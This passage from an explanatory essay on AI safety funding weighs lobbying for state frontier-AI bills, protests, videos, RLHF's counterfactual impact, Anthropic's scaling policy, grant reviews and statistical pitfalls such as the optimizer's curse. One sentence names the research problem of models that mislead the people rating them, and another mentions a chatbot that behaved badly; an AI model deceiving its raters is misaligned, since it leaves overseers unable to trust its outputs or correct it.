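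Other studies have also struggled to detect an effect of lobbying. *Writing Your Representatives* describes a book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which found that neither lobbying spending nor campaign donations predicted who got their way. The researchers doubted that money was useless, and suggested that spending by opposing sides might cancel out. In 2024, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer reported four field experiments in which professional lobbyists approached some state legislators and not others. The lobbying had no significant effect on legislators' positions. But only three lobbyists took part, and they met each legislator once or twice, whereas lobbyists usually say their influence comes from relationships built over years. These studies are a reason to doubt claims that a few meetings have a large effect, but they provide little evidence about a lobbyist who has worked with the same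 committee for a decade.

### Four bills on frontier AI

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, in 2024. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly requires disclosure. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

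Campaigning for a strong bill that fails can be a sensible first step, even though an evaluator who counted laws passed would have given the campaign for SB 1047 a score of zero at the end of 2024. Suppose a strong bill would remove 10 basis points of risk and has a 50% chance of passing, while a weak one would remove 6 and has a 90% chance. If the strong bill fails, its supporters can try the weak one a year later, with the same 20% chance that the dangerous system arrives first. Starting with the strong bill removes 7.2 basis points in expectation, compared with 5.8 for trying the weak bill in both years. This assumes that the first defeat doesn't hurt the second bill's chances. Nobody can say whether SB 53 passed because of the fight over SB 1047 or would have passed sooner without it, because we can't observe what would have happened in California without that fight.

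The effect of advocacy is easier to trace in Illinois. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that SB 315 passed by 52 votes to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. At these margins, the bill would have passed even without an advocate who won it ten votes. Any effect must have come earlier, when legislators chose the bill's contents and decided whether to bring it to a vote.

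The non-profit Secure AI backed the bill's requirement for outside auditors, which the trade group TechNet criticised because no national standards exist for such audits. The requirement stayed in the bill, and amendments clarified who could do the audits and what they should cover. Secure AI could probably show that it asked for these changes, and WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) names Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, among the advocates who helped shape the bill. But the amendments also answered concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, and the bill's House sponsor said he kept the audits because legislators had checked that enough firms could do them. An evaluator would need drafts and emails to find out who first asked for which wording, and whether anyone else would have asked for it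 later.

Even full credit for the audits might be worth little. The law covers only a handful of very large developers. Most of its rules resemble those in California and New York, so its main addition is annual audits. According to Wisor, auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a company could follow its framework and still release a risky model. The maximum fine is $3 million, which is 0.6% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the main duties apply.

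The law also has to take effect before the dangerous system arrives. Legislators moved its start from 2027 to 2028. If the system has a 20% chance of arriving each year, there is a 28% chance that it arrives between the signing and January 2028. Congress might also override the law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan 2026 proposal that would stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI development.

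Suppose Secure AI raised the chance that the audits stayed in the bill by 20 percentage points, the law has a 60% chance of surviving, and the audits would remove one basis point of risk:

> 0.2 × 0.72 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.09 basis points

If this took $1 million of lobbying, it cost about $12 million per basis point. Only the 0.72 draws on the bill's actual timetable, and it also depends on the assumed 20%.

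The four bills also aren't four separate tests of advocacy, because legislators in Illinois modelled theirs on the other states' laws. Cotton-Barratt suggests in *Areas of endeavour* that lobbying for a range of related policies might have logarithmic returns, but only if the individual goals aren't too similar. These bills are very similar, so success in one state may have made the next campaign cheaper. In that case, a campaigner in California deserves part of the credit for the Illinois bill, and the next state's campaign may cost less than the average so far.

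### When companies support a bill

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Their support probably helped it pass, but it might also mean that the bill requires little beyond what they already do under their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI also had a reason to support the bill that was unrelated to its strength. The large developers feared a patchwork of state rules, and OpenAI's representative told legislators that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction.

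The terms of the calculation therefore depend on each other. Suppose a bill that companies support has a 90% chance of passing and would remove 2 basis points, and advocates can raise that chance by only one percentage point. A bill that companies oppose has a 20% chance of passing and would remove 10 basis points, and advocates can raise that chance by five points. If both laws would survive, advocacy is worth 0.02 basis points on the first bill and 0.5 on the second. Yet the group that worked on the first bill is much more likely to have a law to show its donors.

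A company might oppose a bill because its rules would be expensive and pointless, so opposition does not prove that a bill is strong. An evaluator has to read the bill and judge how it would change a company's behaviour.

### The price of changing a vote

The evidence on messages from voters is better than the evidence on lobbying. In two randomised trials, volunteers contacted some state legislators about a bill and did not contact others. In New Hampshire, an average of three emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, and in Michigan, 22 or more phone calls raised it by 12 points.

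*Writing Your Representatives* combines somewhat smaller effects with congressional records, which show how often a few votes would have changed a result. Counting the value of volunteers' time, its median estimates of the cost of changing one outcome are $440,000 in Michigan's legislature, $3.1 million in California's and $58 million in Congress. The 90% range for Congress is $4 million to $500 million. Using expected values lowers the estimate for Congress to $17 million, because the optimistic end of the range contributes most of the expected votes. The analyst was uneasy about this method because it makes a campaign look better when less is known about it.

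A federal law that cost $58 million and had a 50% chance of survival would have to reduce risk by only 1.2 basis points to match safety research at $100 million per basis point. But winning a vote doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. SB 1047 passed the legislature and was then vetoed. The model is also of little use for bills like SB 315, where the vote wasn't close, and its estimates come from two trials that each covered one bill. A campaign that sent two million messages would probably also lead opponents to organise their own campaign.

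### Protests

People protest more where a cause is already popular, which makes the effect of protests hard to isolate. *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five studies that address this by using weather, since rain keeps people at home and unexpected rain has little to do with their politics. Each additional Tea Party protester in 2009 was associated with about 13 more Republican votes at a later election, and each additional participant in the 2017 Women's March with about three more votes for female candidates. Another study found that places with rain on the first Earth Day in 1970 had more birth defects a decade later, presumably because smaller demonstrations led to weaker support for pollution controls.

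Dickens rejected a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because rain in six of nine comparison periods also seemed to predict the election result, but he is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. He had donated to PauseAI US and says he would prefer this conclusion. One reader of *Protest movements*, an earlier review of protest research, objected that it graded evidence by the number of supporting studies, even though 1,000 studies of something useless would produce about 50 significant results by chance.

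At the rates above, a protest of 200 people would move about 600 to 2,500 votes. But the evidence comes from nationwide protests, and Dickens found no good evidence on small ones. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he said he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US and suggested that its letter-writing campaigns might matter more than its protests, which had not yet had a large visible effect.

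### Videos about AI safety

Online videos have public viewing figures, so their output is easier to measure. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels by dividing this unit by their costs:

> quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The audience score is 1 for a random person and higher for more influential viewers. Fidelity measures how well the video conveys an important point, compared with Robert Miles's AI safety videos. The message score ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is exactly what the evaluator wants people to hear and −1 is the opposite. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

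Trazzi, who makes short videos for TikTok, replied that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his videos' viewing time by a factor of ten and had counted his costs as $24,000 instead of $8,000. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because unpaid work also takes time. With Trazzi's viewing time and the $24,000 cost, the score would be about 130.

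Other critics objected to the unit. Dickens argued that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. He ranked channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok videos came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch replied that short clips rarely make anyone act. One creator pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one, which is some evidence for Abramovitch's claim.

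The scores are also averages, not marginal effects, and they don't show how much a minute of viewing reduces risk. Videos might reduce risk by leading viewers into AI safety careers. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and Abramovitch estimates that the videos have cost about $1 million in total. That is about $330,000 per career if there were only three. There are probably more, but some of these people might have found the field another way.

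### Backlash

Advocacy can also make a good law less likely, so the calculation needs a negative term:

> net impact = expected risk removed − (rise in the chance of a backlash × risk the backlash would add)

The campaign in the opening example removed 0.25 basis points. Suppose existing state laws remove 4 basis points, and the campaign raises the chance that Congress cancels them by two percentage points. The expected loss is 0.08 basis points, which leaves a net benefit of 0.17. If the campaign raised that chance by more than about six percentage points, it would do net harm.

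The best evidence of backlash comes from violent protests. Dickens describes a study of the 1960s civil rights movement, again based on rainfall, in which violent protests reduced support in elections. He estimated the chance that a protest would backfire at about 20% for all protests together and close to zero for peaceful protests alone, but he warns against relying on the second figure because it rests on so few studies. He also found mixed evidence on disruptive protests, such as blockades of company offices.

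Nobody has measured whether campaigns for state AI laws make the federal government more likely to override those laws. Even if they do, the campaigns may still do some good. The draft House bill that would block state laws for three years would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If Congress passed it in response to the state laws, the campaigns would have helped produce a national rule, and their net effect would depend on whether that rule was stronger than the laws it replaced.

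## Judging past work and evaluating organisations

Nobody can observe how much risk safety work has removed so far, but people can ask what would have happened without past work that changed what AI companies or governments did. They have debated this question at length for a training method, the companies' safety policies and the founding of the companies themselves.

### A safety technique that made AI more useful

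From 2017 to early 2021, Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. He thought researchers would struggle with harder problems, such as models that mislead the people rating them, until someone had built the basic version. Critics reply that RLHF made models easier to sell and so brought dangerous AI closer. *What just happened?* argues more broadly that "alignment research" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned into work that made AI more capable.

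Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, guesses that his work on RLHF brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who had helped to run the Long-Term Future Fund, replied that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and owed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano accepted that sum once he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. But he thought an increase of 2–5% would speed up AI by only a week or two. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the new money to go straight into building human-level AI.

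They also disagreed about whether something else could have replaced RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and an earlier one trained on examples of good answers. Then Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, that behaved much worse than ChatGPT. Habryka concluded that a company couldn't sell a chatbot without RLHF. Another reader thought Microsoft had trained the Bing chatbot badly, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

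One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. A speed-up brings forward benefits as well as harm, so judging the work requires comparing the two.

How much safety work is lost with each week depends on why the field grows. If it grows over time regardless of AI progress, the lost week comes at the end, when perhaps 3,000 people are working on safety, and the field loses 58 researcher-years. If it grows because AI advances, its growth also happens sooner, and the field loses a week like those of 2018, when it had about 50 people, or about one researcher-year. Christiano makes the second argument. On these assumptions, even Habryka's 16 weeks could mean losing anywhere from 15 to 920 researcher-years.

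Christiano finds a different objection more convincing. The more ambitious methods he hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well on the models of the time, so safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

Without the safety community, companies would probably still have adopted RLHF or a cruder substitute once they had chatbots to sell, perhaps a year or two later than they did. Christiano says that John Schulman's team, for example, which he believes built ChatGPT, would have developed something equally good. But Habryka points out that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so his team might not have existed without the community.

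### Companies' safety policies

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied safeguards to tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Holden Karnofsky had developed the general idea with METR that year, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy.

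Karnofsky (2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) believes that without something like this policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work required cooperation across many departments, including from people who had other priorities and their own views of the danger. A public target backed by the company's leaders made it harder for them to put the work off. Anthropic switched on the stronger safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low.

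The policy may also have influenced other companies. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require such frameworks. But the other companies might have adopted them without Anthropic's example. Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) reports that researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several non-profits had published a joint framework for testing models in May, four months before Anthropic's policy. This is a reason to give Anthropic less credit, but not to give the safety community less, since many of the people involved belonged to it.

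The tests have been less decisive than their designers hoped. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and Anthropic will struggle to persuade governments to act while it is unsure itself.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most ambitious part of the policy, a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if necessary, and the company argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the commitment had put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because staff knew that the company might have to stop work if they declared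 a model to be past the next threshold. He also worries that the earlier focus on preventing the theft of models took effort away from more ordinary security.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Williams and Freund reply that the policy always had an escape clause and that they never expected Anthropic to pause. They prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they welcome its new risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return.

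Anyone valuing a voluntary promise should therefore multiply what it would be worth if kept by the chance that the company will keep it when doing so becomes expensive. Someone who valued the policy in 2024 mainly for the promise to pause, and thought it had a 50% chance of being kept, might now put that chance at 5%. That would cut the promise's estimated value by 90%, although the safeguards against weapons remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July, so the estimate may need updating again.

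Without the safety community, AI companies would probably still have blocked some questions about weapons, because a scandal would drive customers away. They would have had less reason to look for dangers that no customer had encountered, or to publish what they found. The evidence of a benefit is better here than for RLHF, but much of it comes from people who designed the policy or carried it out.

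### Warnings that may have helped to start the race

The most serious charge against the early safety community is that it helped create the companies it now worries about. In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate its development. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023) presents this as a retort to Yudkowsky's attacks on companies like Altman's, so Altman may have been exaggerating.

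Two other sources support the claim about DeepMind. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also says he helped introduce the founders to their first funder. DeepMind might have found another investor, but this could have taken a while because few people were funding work on human-level AI at the time.

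Other accounts of why OpenAI was founded emphasise rivalry. Fortune (2023) reports that its founders made it a non-profit in response to Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind, because they feared a Google monopoly. In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says they also did not trust DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, with so much power. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to form Anthropic. These accounts of OpenAI's founding are compatible with Altman's, because people worry about who will control extremely powerful AI only if they expect someone to build it, and Yudkowsky had helped to spread that expectation.

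One defence is that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway, and it is better for people who worry about safety to lead. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argues that a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace, while many competing companies would have little time for it. That defence is weaker if nobody has a clear lead. Karnofsky opposed a commitment to pause partly because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

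Without the early warnings, today's AI would probably have arrived later, but nobody knows whether by months or years. Fewer people would have been ready to study the dangers, and the leading companies might have cared less about them. If the warnings brought powerful AI forward by one year, the acceleration was more than three times the largest effect Habryka claimed for ChatGPT. In that case, the field could have done net harm even if all its later research was useful. A donor today can't undo any past acceleration, so it matters to her only if the work she funds might also speed up AI, for example by impressing investors with what AI can do.

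### Checking old grants

Grants are small and numerous, so a reviewer can check a whole batch. Sempere reviewed 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, worth $803,650 in total. The 11 grants that did at least as well as expected had received 41% of the money, and the six he found very little about had received 36%.

He described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, although 11 out of 23 is 48%. If all six untraceable projects had succeeded, the rate would be 74%. He followed up some of them and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures.

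Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Even if none of the untraceable projects succeeded, including those five could put the success rate between 39% and 57%. The two rounds may not represent the fund's usual choices either. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the fund reopened applications for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and the whole round totalled $875,150.

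A project can succeed even if the grant made little difference. One grantee ran a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. He said the $50,000 grant kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. If he is right, the grant had a large effect on the centre, but Sempere could not judge from public information whether it did, or how much the centre affected AI risk.

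The grant to Robert Miles raises the same problem. Miles was also receiving about $12,000 a year from supporters, so Sempere didn't give the fund all the credit for his videos. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* claims that its team, then working for the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to back him, when other funders were sceptical. That would make the grant hard to replace, but funders tend to advertise their best cases.

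### What evaluators treat as evidence

Evaluators of organisations have disagreed about what to look for. In 2012 Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He looked for achievements and endorsements that an outsider could check and found few. He also disputed the institute's main arguments about how AI would become dangerous, and declined to recommend it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which he led by then, gave the institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. Requiring evidence that outsiders can check protects donors from groups that are persuasive but achieve little, but it also puts anyone working on a problem that few outsiders take seriously yet at a disadvantage.

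A writer known as Larks published yearly reviews of AI safety organisations until 2021. He read each organisation's research and looked at its finances, including its reserves. Trazzi notes that Larks didn't give concrete measures of impact. His approach suits groups that publish papers, but it would undervalue one that advises officials in private.

Sempere's shallow evaluations of 2021 came closer to calculating an organisation's impact. He listed the questions someone would have to answer to estimate it, and used public documents to give rough answers for several organisations. A reader who disagrees with one answer can change it and see how that affects the result, which isn't possible with an overall verdict.

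The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on the judgement of several recommenders. Each says how valuable the next dollar to an organisation would be, and how quickly that value falls as the organisation gets more. Software then divides the money as if the recommenders had taken turns spending it on whatever each rated highest.

Giving each recommender control of a share of the money can produce very different grants from averaging their scores. Suppose three recommenders value a dollar for one project at 9, 0 and 0, and a dollar for another at 4 each. A committee that averages their scores would give everything to the second project, because its average is 4 and the first project's is 3. If each recommender controls a third of the money, the first project gets a third. That is useful when one person has noticed something the others missed, but it also lets one mistaken enthusiast fund a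 bad project.

Mowshowitz has been one of these recommenders, and he draws on the experience in his guides to non-profits. He gives his own opinion of each organisation and urges donors to think for themselves. His guides can cover groups that publish little, but donors can't check most of what he bases his opinions on, so they have to decide how far to trust him.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

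GiveWell estimates how much good a global health charity does per dollar and publishes its reasoning. Trazzi asked whether similar public analyses existed for AI safety charities. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before joining Open Philanthropy, named several obstacles besides how quickly such estimates go out of date. She believed that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years, which is longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. She also said that comparing AI safety charities with health charities depends on philosophical questions, such as how much future people count, and that there are probably fewer small and medium-sized donors who would act on the results.

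Philosophical disagreement is a better argument against a single ranking than against estimates in general. The researcher Neel Nanda suggested in the same discussion that evaluators could state their assumptions and estimate what another $1 million would achieve if those assumptions were true. Donors with different views would then use different estimates. Michael Dickens agreed that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour, and that changing the made-up inputs would radically change the results, but he still thought people should work more on such estimates.

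The shortage of donors may have mattered most, and the expected gifts from Anthropic's staff could end it. Suppose an evaluation costs $200,000 and leads donors to choose projects that are 10% better. If it guides $1 million in donations, the improvement is worth $100,000, which is less than the evaluation cost, but if it guides $20 million, the improvement is worth $2 million.

Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, gave more social reasons. AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, few are good at evaluation, and publishing criticism of acquaintances takes a thick skin. The largest funders already have money to give, so publishing their analyses would gain them little and expose them to criticism. Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

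An attempt at a public evaluation soon ran into these problems. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes about 20 hours of work on whether Manifund could play GiveWell's role. Of more than 50 organisations, the author focused on 13 that might help make superintelligent AI safe. Six of these were publicly seeking donations, but the author was unsure how to rank them, mainly because it was unclear why larger funders hadn't already supported them.

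Outsiders can't tell whether a large funder rejected a project or never assessed it, but knowing which can change a donor's decision. Suppose half of all small projects are good, and a large funder accepts 60% of the good ones it assesses and 10% of the bad ones. A project it rejected has only a 31% chance of being good, while one it never assessed still has a 50% chance.

### Public databases and automated forecasts

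*We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database of AI safety projects that need money. Grantees would keep their own entries up to date, including how long their money will last and where else they have applied. Experienced reviewers would publish their favourites with reasons. To test the idea, the organisers planned to give away $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. They aimed to decide within weeks and publish every application, review and decision.

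This would save funders from gathering the same facts separately and let them see whether a project had already found money. It wouldn't estimate how much a project reduces risk, and it would need enough good reviewers. An earlier platform scored projects by combining the past choices of many donors, but *The GiveWiki’s Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* reports that only 36 people had imported their donation records. Most of the platform's data came from public sources, which favour well-known organisations, so a low score was weak evidence that a project was poor.

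*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) tries to estimate the counterfactual directly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had its AI system predict an outcome for each of 18 funding requests, with and without the donation. The prediction without the donation allows for other donors stepping in. Each outcome was a public action by an outsider that involved effort or risk, such as a parliamentarian signing a statement, before the end of 2028. The table shows five of the requests, with the cost per percentage point calculated from FutureSearch's figures.

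| Organisation | Full request | Chance without the gift | Chance with the full gift | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $57,000 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |
| Forethought | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | $322,000 |

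ControlAI has the largest gain of all 18, but each point of gain costs less than a sixth as much at AI Safety Camp. The forecasts also show diminishing returns. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance by 15 points, and the next $750,000 raises it by 16.

A donor still can't rank the organisations by cost, because their outcomes differ in difficulty and importance. Having other safety groups adopt two camp projects may be worth much less than having 250 parliamentarians sign ControlAI's statements. Results at the end of 2028 won't show whether the forecasts were right about the effect of a gift, because each project will have received only one amount of money and nobody will see what it would have done with another. A FutureSearch employee wrote the post and acknowledges that FutureSearch's system may give too little weight to warning signs that barely affect the chosen outcome.

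### Conflicts of interest and private information

In a small field, the people who know most about an organisation have often worked with it, funded it or applied to it for a job. In the comments on Mowshowitz's guide, a reader who supported his recommendation of the research group Orthogonal mentioned hoping to work there one day. Chen, who runs Manifund, advises grantmaking.ai and helped to plan its first grants, which it was making in partnership with Manifund. A donor should know about these connections, but they don't make anyone's judgement wrong, and leaving out everyone who has one would remove much of the knowledge she needs.

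Evaluators also keep their harshest judgements private. Sempere showed his full grant reviews to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them. He thought that a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that his own grade might be wrong. He also declined to evaluate grantees who had told him things about themselves without expecting an evaluation.

Public reviews are too favourable when critics stay silent. If four of ten reviewers like a project and the other six say nothing, a donor sees four endorsements. Brooks was undecided about how grantmaking.ai should handle criticism, and one option was to show negative comments only to verified funders. Those funders would be better informed, but a project's staff couldn't correct mistakes in comments they couldn't see.

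A reviewer could tell applicants the main reason for a rejection and, with the applicant's permission, share it with other funders. Funders could also record what they expect from each grant before they make it, and ask someone without ties to the grantee to check the results two years later. Sempere had to work out many of the fund's expectations himself because its published reasons were sometimes unclear to him.

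## How far the estimates can be trusted

The highest published cost of a basis point is 20,000 times the lowest, so most of the figures must be badly wrong. Some of the error comes from the individual guesses, and the rest comes from how people combine them, summarise the results and choose between projects.

### Multiplying guesses

Suppose an estimate is the product of five factors, and the estimator is 90% sure that each true value lies between a third of her guess and three times her guess. If all five guesses were three times too high, the answer would be 243 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, though, and on a logarithmic scale their combined spread grows only with the square root of the number of factors:

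> 90% range of the product = a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, either way

Multiplying independent factors like these increases the uncertainty. Each input is uncertain by a factor of three, and the product by a factor of 12. NunoSempere's remark that multiplying many wide distributions often produces a narrower one is therefore wrong here. The product's range is narrow only compared with 243, the result of multiplying five factors of three.

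The range also depends on whether the errors are related:

| Errors in the five guesses | 90% range of the product, either way |
|---|---|
| Two partly offset each other (correlation of −0.5) | Factor of 9 |
| Independent | Factor of 12 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.3 | Factor of 38 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | Factor of 70 |
| All move together | Factor of 243 |

When one person chooses all the inputs, the errors in them are likely to be positively correlated. Someone who wants a career in AI safety to be worthwhile may overrate the danger, the value of research and her own ability. Other errors offset each other. If she thinks the problem is harder than it is, she will probably set the risk too high and the fraction of it that a year of work removes too low.

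### Means and medians

NunoSempere's model of AI safety research gives a median cost of $27 million per basis point of risk removed, but a mean of $94 billion, because the field removes almost no risk in some simulations. The standard deviation is 750 times the mean, which can happen only if a few simulations out of hundreds of thousands account for most of the total. Running the model again could therefore give a very different mean.

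In the same simulations, $1 million reduces risk by an average of 0.136 basis points, which works out at $7.4 million per basis point. A single model therefore gives prices of $7.4 million, $27 million and $94 billion per basis point.

A donor with a fixed sum should compare grants by the average number of basis points of risk they remove per dollar, because that measures the expected reduction in risk. Suppose one $10 million grant is equally likely to remove 10 basis points or 0.01, and another is certain to remove one. The first is better because it removes about five on average. But its cost per basis point is either $1 million or $1 billion, which averages about $500 million, while the second grant's is $10 million. Ranking the grants by average cost per basis point would therefore put the worse one first.

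NunoSempere's own results show the same reversal. He would reject any project that costs more than his highest threshold, which has a mean of $6.6 billion per basis point. AI safety research fails that test when judged by its mean cost per basis point, but is about 200 times better than the threshold when judged by its mean basis points per dollar.

Medians avoid this problem, since the median cost is the same whichever quantity is the numerator. But a median doesn't reflect how good the good outcomes are. For example, a project with a 40% chance of removing 100 basis points and a 60% chance of removing none has a median effect of zero.

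### The optimizer's curse

Donors fund the projects that score highest, and a project often scores highest partly because the errors in its estimate were favourable. If three projects are all worthless, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for the size of the effect after finding a mistake in their simulation, but still found that it shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

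The correction combines the estimate with a *prior*, which is what one would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. Let 0 stand for a typical project and 2 for one that is 100 times better, so that the scale is in powers of ten. True values have a standard deviation of τ around the typical project, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of *s*. Bayes' rule weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances:

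> corrected value = (0/τ² + estimate/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²) = estimate / (1 + (s/τ)²)

If τ is 1 and *s* is 1.5, the adjusted estimate is 31% as far from the typical project as the original. A project that looks 100 times better than typical has an estimate of 2 on the log10 scale, which falls to 0.62. We should therefore expect the project to be about four times better than typical (10^0.62 ≈ 4).

That figure is a median. A random project has a small chance of being extraordinarily good, which raises its mean, so the promising project's mean is only 1.8 times as high.

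The correction can reverse a comparison between an AI safety project and a malaria charity, though it doesn't reorder projects whose estimates are equally reliable. A malaria charity estimated at ten times typical, with an error of only 0.3, would have a corrected value of about eight times typical if τ is 1, compared with four for the safety project. But if the true values of safety projects are more spread out, with a τ of 1.5, the safety project's corrected value is ten times typical, which is higher than the charity's.

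titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 projects, half of them with errors four times as large as the others. The true values had the same spread in both groups. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative project 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative projects altogether saved nearly twice as many lives, and correcting every estimate did better still.

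In practice, people can't observe τ or *s*, only the spread of the estimates, which in the first example is √(1 + 2.25), or 1.8 powers of ten. If the error is really 1.2, the same spread implies that the project is 13 times better than typical. If the error is 1.7, the project is only 1.7 times better. A *hierarchical model* estimates the spreads from many projects at once, and according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), two papers published a year apart took this approach. But even a hierarchical model needs some evidence about how large the errors are, and AI safety has no final results that could supply it.

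Errors that all the projects share don't favour any one of them. If every safety estimate uses the same 5% risk reduction per doubling, a mistake in that number doesn't change their ranking, so treating their errors as independent would make the correction too large.

### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky had applied this reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Someone who ignores how reliable the averages are would choose a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Karnofsky preferred the method of a beer review site, which in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that method, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

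He was especially suspicious of extravagant claims. Suppose the value of ordinary actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a project is worth *X*, with an error as large as *X*. The correction gives *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. A donor who instead assumed that the claim was 99.99% likely to be wrong, and multiplied it by 0.0001, would still value a claim of one billion at 100,000.

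Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula for Karnofsky. Karnofsky didn't recommend using it mechanically, because he thought people know far more about what to expect from a charity than they can write down as a prior. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

Toby Ord replied that this was an objection to unadjusted estimates, and that donors should still maximise correctly calculated expected value. He also denied that values always follow a normal or lognormal distribution. With a thicker-tailed prior, very high estimates can be reduced less. Another commenter, David Barry, assumed a figure of $100 per life saved for the best 5% of charities treating the disease schistosomiasis. A typical one would then save a life for about $4,500 if costs across the middle 95% of those charities vary by a factor of 10,000, or for $260 if they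 vary by only a factor of ten.

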